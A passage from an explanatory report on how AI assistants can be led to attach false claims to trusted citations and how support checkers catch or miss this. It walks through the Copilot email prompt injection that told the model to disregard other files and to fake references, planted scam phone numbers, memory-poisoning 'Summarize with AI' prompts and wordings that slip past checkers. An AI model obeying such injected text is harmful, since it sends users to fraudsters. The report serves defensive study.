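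The HotpotQA results warrant more caution, because models made some of these errors without any attack. Qwen3-8B gave the chosen false answer and cited the trusted source in 13% of cases with no attack and 19% under the full attack. The attack may have added only about six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 questions.

### What this means for the leading assistants

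The six models have roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and are far weaker than the models behind the leading assistants of late 2026. Guo did not attack any public assistant, so how often CiteShade would work on one is unknown.

Two recent studies examine a related problem in more capable search systems. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests whether AI agents that search the web endorse something that planted pages promote. In one of its setups, an authoritative-looking page, a review and a forum post refer to one another. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) grades whether an agent adopts a fake document's claim, rejects it or becomes unable to answer. An answer that adopts the claim gets the same grade whether it credits the fake document or a trusted one, so this kind of test doesn't reveal whether the claim was laundered through a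 trusted source.

Selvam and Ghosh measured which sources GPT-5.4 credits, but none of their pages was false. Their results suggest that an attacker could gain less from position than results from the small models imply. However, GPT-5.4's answers contained a median of 29 citation markers pointing to six documents, whereas about half of the reference model's ordinary answers contained none. More markers give a trusted source more chances to appear beside a false claim. Stronger models may also be better at noticing that the campsite and the county disagree. Only a direct test could show which of these opposing effects matters more.

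### The wrong bank details in Copilot

In a demonstration, Zenity got Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product, to credit a false claim to a source that never made it at least once. Michael Bargury, the firm's chief technology officer, presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, and MITRE lists it in ATLAS as case AML.CS0026. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's files and messages. In the demonstration, an employee who needed to make a wire transfer asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details.

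The attacker had already sent the employee an email. Copilot indexed every incoming email, including unopened ones, so the attacker needed no access to the company's systems. The email contained false bank details, worded to match the question the employee was likely to ask. It also contained a prompt injection that the researchers had hidden from the recipient.

The hidden text made the false details look like an extract from a document Copilot had retrieved. It also included an instruction to disregard other files and controlled how Copilot wrote its reference. To find wording that worked, the researchers experimented on a separate copy of Copilot and studied its replies for clues to how it marked retrieved text.

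Copilot then gave the employee the attacker's account details instead of the supplier's. According to Zenity Labs, the reference beside them pointed to a reputable file. According to MITRE, the hidden text specified the form of the reference marker, but MITRE doesn't explain how that marker led to the file. Perhaps the marker matched the number of another document on Copilot's list. *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot*, which Zenity Labs published the same week, says more generally that references help users trust Copilot's answers and that attackers can manipulate those references.

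Unlike CiteShade, the Copilot attack relies on instructions and pushes the correct evidence aside. CiteShade's false claim has to compete with that evidence, which is harder for the attacker. Accounts of the Copilot case don't include a success rate, so the attack may have worked nearly every time or only after many attempts. A fraudster might not need a high rate. If one email in twenty worked, sending it to 100 companies would mislead about five of them, and a single large transfer could pay for the whole effort. An employee who opened the reputable file would presumably not find the attacker's account number there, but most people don't open sources.

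Nobody lost money in the demonstration, which MITRE classifies as an exercise rather than an incident. *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes it as a proof of concept, not evidence that criminals were widely using the method.

It is unclear what Microsoft changed in response. The company said at the time that it was investigating and continuously improving its protections, and a Microsoft security manager said that it was working with Bargury on the vulnerabilities, Lazzaro reports. Bargury told TechTarget, in *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*, that Zenity was working with Microsoft on everything in the presentation. Neither Microsoft nor Bargury named a specific fix in these statements. In a February 2026 post about a different technique, Microsoft said that it keeps adding defences against prompt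 injection to Copilot and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occur. It was speaking generally, so the bank-details attack may or may not be among them.

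## What has been found in assistants that the public uses?

Zenity demonstrated what a fraudster could do to Copilot. Other investigators have examined public assistants' answers and found people trying to steal from users, spread political messages and win customers.

To show that an attack on an assistant harmed someone, an investigator would need evidence that somebody meant to influence the assistant, that the assistant passed their material on, and that a user lost something as a result. None of the investigations described here measured all three. Most counted how often a bad link or source appeared in answers to questions that the investigators wrote themselves. An attacker may have planted such a link for assistants to find, but a fraudster may also have built the site for ordinary web users, or the model may have made up the address.

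### Fake customer service numbers

The clearest case of deliberate fraud is a campaign that three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported in September 2026 under the name Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), scammers publish false phone numbers for airlines, banks and travel companies where assistants will find them. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Gemini how to cancel a flight may then get the scammers' number and reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the airline would. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) ("Israeli experts") adds that the operator may ask for card details, and that the planted material includes posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages.

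Thousands of new posts appear every day, many on government and university websites. The method is the same as with the planted Reddit comment, but these sites are more reputable. The scammers also put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers, which gets them past filters but leaves them readable to AI systems. After a website deletes a post, assistants can still draw on copies in web archives.

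Looking for a second source may not help here, because the scammers may have written that one too. Lasker told Globes that people trust a number more when several sources seem to confirm it. The researchers advise checking contact details on the company's own website.

Their detection system found attacks that fake the contact details of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. This count doesn't measure how many of those brands had a fake number given out by an assistant, or how often that happened. The press accounts describe how callers are overcharged but give no number of victims or total losses. The researchers may have a commercial interest, since they built the detection system and Lasker calls the problem "the systemic gap we are working to close today".

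Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fall outside its reward programme for reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed the researchers' report because a model's answers vary from one query to the next, so the results were not reproducible. Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted said the problem wasn't theirs to fix because nobody had broken into their systems.

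OpenAI's reason is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a fake number appears in 5% of answers to a question. A reviewer who asked the question ten times would have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing the number, but about 500 of every 10,000 customers who asked would see it. Google's position is easier to defend, because its reward programme exists to find faults in its own software, and this fault is partly in somebody else's web page. But if every company involved takes a similar view, nobody is responsible for the answer the customer sees.

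### Shops that sell fakes, or nothing

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tried to measure how often assistants send shoppers to the wrong website. In two rounds of tests in September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives some of the questions, such as which websites are best for buying a brand and whether the brand ships internationally.

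Podqi found mentions of risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. These figures include mentions that came with a warning, according to the fullest account, Antipov's (2026) *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* ("ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity send shoppers to fake shops"). Of the answers that mentioned a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% advised against it. So assistants recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers.

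ChatGPT gave most of the warnings, alerting the user in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. If each assistant supplied a third of the answers, the overall figure of 9% implies that Perplexity and Gemini together did so in about 3% of theirs. Leaving out the answers with warnings would lower ChatGPT's rate of answers with a risky site from 8% to about 6% and hardly change the other two assistants' rates.

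Podqi counts shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses as "risky", so its 9% is not a rate of attacks on assistants. A shop that impersonates a brand is deliberate fraud, but its owner may have built it to attract people from ordinary search engines. An abandoned address involves no fraud yet, though a scammer could later buy it and set up a fake shop, which existing answers would then link to.

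Assistants did worst on questions about regional shops and international delivery, where 16% of answers contained a risky site. In some answers, they invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones. Both results fit the data void explanation, since little has been written about small brands and no genuine page exists for a shop that a brand never opened.

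The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. The companies may have improved their systems between the rounds, or the search results may have changed. Google and OpenAI said they keep working on accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests and conceded that no system is perfectly accurate.

Podqi's business benefits from a high rate, and Podqi decided which sites counted as risky. It also wrote the questions, so the rates may not match what real shoppers see. It did not measure how many people followed a link or lost money.

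Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, reported a similar problem in June 2026. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), it found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers. Landymore describes them as copies of well-known brands' defunct websites, designed to steal banking details. In this case the sites were clearly meant to defraud people, whether or not the fraudsters had assistants in mind.

### Addresses that nobody owns yet

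When an assistant makes up a web address, the link leads nowhere at first, but anyone can register the address for a few dollars and put a fake login page there. If an assistant tended to credit statements about Orrin Lake to a "Water Bulletin" at a plausible made-up address, the campsite's owner could ask about the lake a few dozen times, note the address and buy it. Later users who got the same link would find a page the owner had written.

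Netcraft, a security firm that sells protection against phishing (stealing passwords through fake pages), tested how often this opportunity arises. In 2025 it asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the brands did not control 34% of the 131 hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the site) in the answers. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbots Frequently Get Login URLs Wrong, Netcraft Warns* gives the breakdown.

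| What the hostname led to | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|
| A site that the brand owned | 66% |
| Nothing: unregistered, parked or inactive | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5% |

Netcraft's figures don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could be sent to a site that the brand doesn't own, because Netcraft counted each different hostname once, however often the model gave it. If the model gave a bank's correct address in 99 answers and a made-up one in one answer, half of the hostnames would be wrong, but only 1% of users would get the wrong one. Correct addresses probably recur more often than made-up ones, so the risk to a user was probably well below 34%.

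No row of the breakdown consists of phishing sites, although Search Engine Journal also writes that chatbots "are frequently directing users to phishing sites". The 29% were domains that a phisher could have used. Netcraft did find one live phishing link elsewhere, which was the first source Perplexity gave when asked for the Wells Fargo login page, according to SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say*.

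A year later, Netcraft put nearly 3,000 questions about brands' web pages to four AI answer engines. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports that this time some of the links led to working sites under attackers' control, and that the share varied between engines. Netcraft's first test mostly turned up addresses that a model had made up, but an answer engine that searches the web can also find phishing pages that already exist. We therefore can't tell from the two tests how many of the live sites are at addresses that a model invented and criminals then registered.

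The same trap exists for software. Programmers install *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public registry, and AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and get it onto the computer of anyone who follows the recommendation. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. About 20% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The average was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones.

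An invented package name is only useful to an attacker if the model produces it again for somebody else. The researchers took a sample of the prompts that had led to invented names and reran each one ten times. In those reruns, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker could find the names that recur by repeating a prompt a few times. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and a current coding assistant that looks up a package before recommending it should invent fewer names.

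Bar Lanyado, then at the security firm Lasso, tried a harmless version of this attack by publishing an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models had invented. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. This shows that people install packages under such names, but an AI may not have recommended the package to all of them. Software from the AI company Hugging Face includes a real command with the same name, so some programmers could have guessed it themselves.

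An attacker doesn't always need the model to get an address wrong. In May 2026 security researchers disclosed a technique called ChatGPhish, which let whoever wrote a web page place links in the chat window when a user asked an assistant to summarise that page. The links would appear where people expect links from the assistant, so somebody who is careful on an unfamiliar website might be less careful there. The disclosure concerned a weakness that attackers could have used, and is not evidence that anyone lost money through it.

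### Election answers and the publishers behind them

Political publishers can benefit from a citation without saying anything false. In the United States, some political groups run websites that look like local newspapers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether chatbots cite such sites and tell readers who runs them, and published the results in *Politico* in September 2026, before the midterm elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one of these sites, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

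The published percentages fit exactly with 24 answers from each chatbot.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

With so few answers, the ranking is unreliable. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and about 15% to 49% for Grok, so those two probably differ, but the five in between could easily rank in a different order in another test.

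The 48.2% probably doesn't apply to election questions in general either. Novaknown says that the prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, which would fit two questions per site. If NewsGuard wrote its questions around subjects that those sites had covered, it would find them cited more often than an ordinary voter would. Of the 81 answers that cited one of the sites, 80 didn't mention its politics. That finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how often the sites came up.

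Alaska, which had a close Senate race, has two publications whose names don't show who runs them. American Independent Media runs *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation runs *The Alaska Navigator*. *The Alaska Independent* also has a similar name to the *Juneau Independent*, an unconnected local newspaper that reported who was running the two sites. In 13 of the 168 answers, a partisan site was the only source that the chatbot named in its text, though other links sometimes followed.

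All four questions from the lake example could have good answers here, but the reader has no reason to wonder what the publisher left out. The audit doesn't show that anyone designed the sites to influence chatbots, and their owners presumably also want human readers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period, which could explain the gap without any political preference in the models.

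NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it profits from concern about unlabelled sources. Novaknown reports no replies from the chatbot companies. A Pew survey from February 2026 found that 13% of American adults get news from chatbots, which suggests how many people might see such answers. NewsGuard didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs or vote.

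### Writing for machines

In another case, there is strong evidence of an intent to influence chatbots but little evidence that it worked. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) summarises reports about a website that claimed to belong to an American think tank. In nine days the site published a hundred "reports" totalling more than half a million words. Seventy-three of them appeared within two days, none with a named author. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military involvement abroad, traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontractors. *The Guardian* described the project as an attempt to "prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments".

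Few people would read half a million words from an unknown institute, so the volume suggests that the intended readers were machines. But the account in Columbia Journalism Review doesn't say how many chatbot answers cited the site or repeated its arguments. There is some reason to doubt that the site had much effect, because when researchers planted their own pages in experiments, new websites did badly, especially on subjects that already had plenty of coverage.

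People have also inferred intent from the volume of material published by the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, argued in early 2025 that the network might be *grooming* language models, that is, flooding the web with text so that models absorb it. The sites publish millions of articles a year and are awkward for people to use, so human readers are an unlikely target.

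NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They found little evidence of grooming, and think chatbots cite these sites mainly when few reliable sources cover the question (a data void).

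The two audits differ more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they linked to the network. NewsGuard found links to the network's stories in 56 of its 450 answers, or 12%, which isn't far from the other audit's 8%. The large gap in repeated claims is probably due in large part to the questions. NewsGuard asked about known falsehoods in three styles, one of which imitated a person who wants help spreading the claim. Its method also can't show that a chatbot got a false claim from the Pravda network, since Russian state media and social media accounts had often spread the same one. Roughly 150 answers repeated a false claim, and at most 56 of those included a link to the network.

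Alyukov and colleagues make a good case that chatbots can end up citing Pravda pages without any successful manipulation, but their test can't show what the network's operators intended. The operators might be trying to groom models and mostly failing, or they might be cheaply republishing articles with no particular audience in mind. Either way, the result is the same for someone who asks about a subject that reliable publishers have barely covered. Those publishers could prevent some of this by covering the subject themselves.

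### Companies that ask to be remembered

The commercial attempts that Microsoft described in February 2026 came from ordinary businesses. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens an assistant in the visitor's own account with a prompt already filled in. The button appears only to request a summary of the page, but some companies had added a second request to the prompt, such as asking the assistant to remember the company "as a trusted source for citations".

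Several assistants now have a memory, which carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Suppose the Orrin Lake campsite had such a button on its page about hiking trails, and a visitor clicked it in May. If the same person asked in August whether the lake was open, the assistant might favour the campsite's announcement because its memory listed the campsite as an authority on the lake. The person would see only the answer and the link, and would probably have forgotten the button.

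Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. One of the companies sold security products. One prompt promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole advertisements, including lists of product features, into the assistant's memory.

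The companies didn't need any technical skill, because free tools generate the links. Microsoft traced the practice to these tools, including a package called CiteMET that is marketed as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many worked. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. It also suggests that the practice is already widespread, but 31 companies is a small number, and we don't know how many others have such buttons without the extra request. The true number is probably higher, though, because a search of emails would miss companies whose buttons appear only on their websites.

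Microsoft has an interest both as the maker of Copilot, one of the assistants that these links target, and as the seller of Defender, a security product for which its post supplies searches to find the links. The post lists protections in Copilot, including filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, and a page where users can inspect and delete what the assistant has remembered. Separating instructions from outside content may help less here than against a planted web page, because the request arrives as if the user had typed it. Filtering may also be difficult, since a user can have good reasons to ask an assistant to remember a favourite source.

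None of the companies was a criminal operation, and the post doesn't identify anyone who lost money. Its examples of ruined businesses and misled parents are hypothetical. But Microsoft points out that many of the promoted sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has learned to trust such a site may also trust what strangers write there. So a company that only wanted more citations could make its customers easier targets for scammers like those behind Dark Sourcery.

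## Can checking that a source supports the claim stop these attacks?

An operator can check each citation before the user sees the answer, even though it can't remove every fake support page from the web. If an assistant wrote "Orrin Lake is open for swimming" and cited the county, software could fetch the county's notice, find that the lake is closed and withhold the sentence. The usefulness of this check depends largely on how many valid citations it also rejects.

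### How a support check works

Software first divides the answer into claims and pairs each claim with its citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary code and no language model. The code splits the text into sentences and applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Assistants often cite this way, but the rule can also pair a source with an unrelated sentence.

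The software then fetches the cited page. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), language models rated the verifiability of medical texts without seeing the sources, so they were rating how well referenced the texts looked. They gave three systems nearly the same average score, although one supplied no structured citations, and they agreed with each other no better than chance. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that fetching only the start of a long page makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is.

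Finally, a model compares the claim with the page. It usually tests whether the page *entails* the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the page must also accept the claim. The page may support the claim, contradict it or not address it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a citation to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The citation fails even though the page is on the right subject.

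### Precision and recall

Two scores summarise the results for a whole answer. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. Suppose the assistant writes four sentences about the lake:

| Statement | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The county has closed the lake to swimming until 1 September. | County notice | Yes |
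| The reason is bacteria in the water. | County notice | Yes |
| The lakeside path is closed too. | Hiking club's guide | No |
| The water is usually warm by June. | None | No source to check |

Citations support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their statement, so precision is 67%. Deleting the hiking club's link would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%, which is why researchers report both.

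If the first sentence were instead "The lake reopened on 1 July" and the assistant credited it to the county's notice, recall would fall to 25% and precision to 33%. Both scores would stay the same if the assistant credited it to the campsite's planted page, which does contain the claim.

Researchers first made these judgements by hand. In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether generated text is attributable to a source, and Liu, Zhang and Liang examined the citations of AI search engines. Gao and colleagues automated the check that same year in a benchmark called ALCE, which *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) describes as one of the first major works on the subject.

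Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that checking only whether a source entails a claim is a poor measure of citation quality. Their method also uses the user's question, the rest of the answer and the other passages the search returned, and its scores correlate strongly with human judgements. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, repair citations after the model has written the answer. They report a relative improvement of 15.46% in their system's accuracy, which would raise a score of 70% to about 81%.

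### How often ordinary citations fail

In February 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, although the team had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 queries produced links to error pages. The study tested whether the tools could find a source, with one attempt per query, so it doesn't measure how often citations fail to support claims.

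A study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC comes closer. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave to news questions in May and June 2025. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini therefore accounts for more than half of the problems, and the combined rate for the other three is about 18%. These problems include answers with no source at all. The questions also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged the assistants to cite that material even when it didn't fit. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since they were pressing regulators to act, according to EBU's *Largest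 study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

Onweller and colleagues ran newer models as research agents on 130 questions and checked the citations automatically. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. More searching lowered the support rate. When the team raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

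These support rates are probably too low. Several of the same researchers later found that models used as checkers reject many claims that the source does support. Suppose a checker rejects 30% of supported claims and accepts 5% of unsupported ones. If it passed 48% of a model's claims, roughly GPT-5.4's overall result, the actual share of claims with support would be (0.48 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 66%, which still leaves about a third without support.

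Errors at this rate make attacks harder to spot. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain a laundered citation and 15% of the other 9,900 contain an accidental citation error. A perfect support checker would flag 1,585 answers, and only about one in sixteen would involve an attack. This hardly matters to the reader, because an unsupported claim is worth catching whatever caused it. But an operator searching the flagged answers for attacks will mostly find accidental errors and may stop looking.

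### A strict checker and 5,841 false alarms

Guo tested a support check against CiteShade, the laundering attack on small models. An independent language model, given strict instructions, compared each claim with its cited source. It rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers (85%) under the full attack. It also rejected 29 of the 49 answers with citations (59%) that the assistant produced without any attack.

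If a system handled 10,000 answers, of which 100 were laundered and the rest correctly cited, this checker would catch about 85 of the laundered ones. It would also raise false alarms on 5,841 (59%) of the other 9,900. Only 1.4% of its alarms would concern an attack, hardly more than the 1% expected if it flagged answers at random.

The 59% rests on 49 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 72%. It may also include some correct rejections. Guo counts every rejection in the attack-free run as a false alarm, but the answers seem to have come from the small reference model, which matched the correct answer on only 46% of the attack-free questions, so some of its citations were presumably bad.

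Many of the errors involved sentences such as "this information is from source 2", which contain no claim to judge. Guo warns that skipping these sentences would create a loophole, because the attack adds a similar sentence. But the attack's sentence names the false answer, so a checker that also had the question could judge it. Joining each empty sentence to the claim it refers to might remove many false alarms without creating the loophole.

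Other checkers do much better, at least on easier material. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York appeal court decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. A language model had written the claims so that the decision supported, contradicted or didn't mention them. The best checker, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% correctly. Across all seven models, 97.8% of the supported claims passed, but so did 15.4% of the claims the decision didn't mention.

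Leung and colleagues tested eight checkers on a report that covered 25 topics and linked to live web pages. They altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date or swapping cause and effect. The checkers caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of change, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the sources supported. Price didn't predict accuracy, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much to run as the cheapest.

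The table applies these error rates to the same 10,000 answers, with one citation in each.

| Checker | Laundered answers caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's strict checker | 85 | 5,841 | 1.4% |
| Leung and colleagues' eight models | 86 to 100 | 1,812 to 4,653 | 2% to 5% |
| Demir and Canbaz's seven models, average | 85 | 218 | 28% |
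| Demir and Canbaz's best model | 96 | Under 50 | At least 66% |

Guo's checker and the average model in Demir and Canbaz's test catch the same number of attacks, but one raises 27 times as many false alarms as the other. So support checks don't necessarily have a high false-alarm rate.

The court test probably overstates how well the checkers work. A model wrote the supported claims directly from the decision, so they match the source closely, and the best checker uses the same model that the researchers used to prepare the data. Real assistants blend several pages into one sentence. Leung and colleagues' test is more realistic in this respect, but only about 115 of its 624 claim–citation pairs had real support, all from a single report.

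Real answers also tend to have more than one citation. Selvam and Ghosh found a median of 29 citation markers in GPT-5.4's answers. If a checker wrongly rejected 2.2% of good citations, each independently, an answer with 29 good citations would have a 1 − 0.978²⁹, or 48%, chance of at least one false alarm. An operator could hardly withhold every flagged answer, but it could mark the sentences whose citations were rejected.

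### Checkers that disagree

Goo and colleagues ran five checkers over the same scientific answers. Depending on the checker, the share of citations called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the checkers mostly agreed on which citations to accept, but when one of them flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

Much of this comes from how strict each checker is. On 208 human-labelled scientific claims, a small specialised model accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but caught 92% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but its result resembles Guo's strict checker's, which suggests that the 59% was not a fluke.

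A vote among checkers may not help much. Demir and Canbaz suggest that voting could substantially reduce errors, since all seven of their models were wrong on only 8 of 3,396 claims. But at least four of the seven were wrong on 158 claims, or 4.7%, so a simple majority would do slightly worse than the best model alone, which was wrong on about 3%.

Goo and colleagues instead set the threshold for an alarm by a statistical rule. They collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported, let the checker give each a score for how well supported it looks, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of bad citations, they flag everything that scores no higher than the k-th score, where

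k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α = 10%, k is 90. If a new bad citation is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among them, so the chance that it falls at or below the 90th score is at least 90%.

An attacker can break the "same kind" condition. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using easy cases, in which the cited passage came from the right scientific article but the wrong part of it. That threshold should have caught 90% of bad citations, but it caught only 37% of a harder set, in which the passage was on the right subject but didn't support the claim. Setting a new threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee but causes more false alarms. This works for honest mistakes, which don't change in response to the threshold, but an attacker can keep looking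 for bad citations that are harder to catch. Goo and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Which attack defeats a perfect check?

Guo argues that even an accurate support check can't distinguish laundering from an honest but unhelpful citation. The check reads only the cited source, which in a laundering attack is a genuine document that doesn't contain the false claim. Nothing in that document shows that the answer came from the campsite's page.

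This is true, but it doesn't show that the check fails to stop laundering. Guo's definition of laundering requires that the cited source not support the claim, so a perfect checker would reject every laundered citation, including the county's notice as a source for "Orrin Lake is open for swimming". The operator can withhold an unsupported sentence without knowing who caused the error, and needs to test which source drove the answer only if it wants to find the page responsible. Guo's experiment therefore shows that one checker was too imprecise to use.

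Guo points out that repairing a rejected citation can hide the fact that the attacker still controls the answer. If the software looks for a better source for "Orrin Lake is open for swimming", it will find the campsite's page and move the link there. The answer is still false, but now it passes the check. Removing the county's name from the citation helps somewhat, but removing the claim would be safer.

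The planted source is the attack that support checks can't stop even in principle, because the campsite's page entails the claim. A more accurate checker is more likely to approve the citation. Goo and colleagues illustrate the gap between support and truth with 843 yes-or-no medical research questions. Their checker's verdicts on support had almost no relationship with which conclusion was right (κ = 0.02, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They present this as expected, since the checker's job is to compare a claim with a passage.

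An attacker can mislead a model without making a false statement. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that adding one accurate sentence drawn from the evidence could lead models to abandon a correct conclusion. Most of these sentences passed a support check.

### Letting software copy the quotation

In a stricter design, software copies the quotation from the stored document instead of having the model write it. Anthropic's Citations feature works this way, so its quotations always match the document.

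The model still writes the claim beside the quotation, and the copying step doesn't compare the two. If a laundering attack succeeded, the user might see "Orrin Lake is open for swimming" next to the county's words "closed to swimming until 1 September". The quotation makes the attack much easier to notice for anyone who reads it, and an automatic checker can compare the claim with one sentence instead of a long page.

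An accurate quotation can still mislead. Suppose the county's notice began "The lake opened for swimming on 1 June" and announced the closure in the next paragraph. If the model pointed to the opening sentence, the software would copy it exactly, and a checker that read only that sentence would probably approve it. Checking the surrounding text too would catch this, but the checker would have more to read.

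### Attempts to fool the checker

If a support check decides which answers users see, attackers have a reason to attack the checker. Researchers have mostly studied this with AI fact-checkers, which search for evidence and decide whether a claim is true. *ADMIT* (2025) shows that planted passages can lead these systems to the wrong verdict. In one test, a single planted passage among 5.4 million succeeded 58% of the time. In *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), the attacker instead words the claim so that the search or the reasoning goes wrong.

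A plain support checker is less exposed to planted passages because it doesn't search. When it tests a claim credited to the county, it reads only the claim and the county's notice. The campsite's owner can't edit the notice, so they can influence the checker only through the wording of the claim. Xu and colleagues' broader method may measure quality better but be a weaker safeguard. Its checker reads everything the search returned, including the campsite's page and any instructions hidden in it, which would give the owner another way to influence the checker.

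The owner may be able to get past the check through wording alone, by making a claim that the source doesn't mention instead of one it contradicts. In Demir and Canbaz's test, the models accepted 15.4% of the claims that the source didn't mention but only 4.3% of those it contradicted. So a checker is probably more likely to accept "The campsite's beach has a filter that keeps the water safe during the closure", with the county's name attached, than "The lake is open", which contradicts the county's notice. The models also filled gaps from their own knowledge. Most of them accepted a claim about leaving the scene of an accident, although the decision cited only the number of the statute. A lawyer might accept that claim too, but filling gaps this way could help an attacker whose claim only sounds like something the source would contain.

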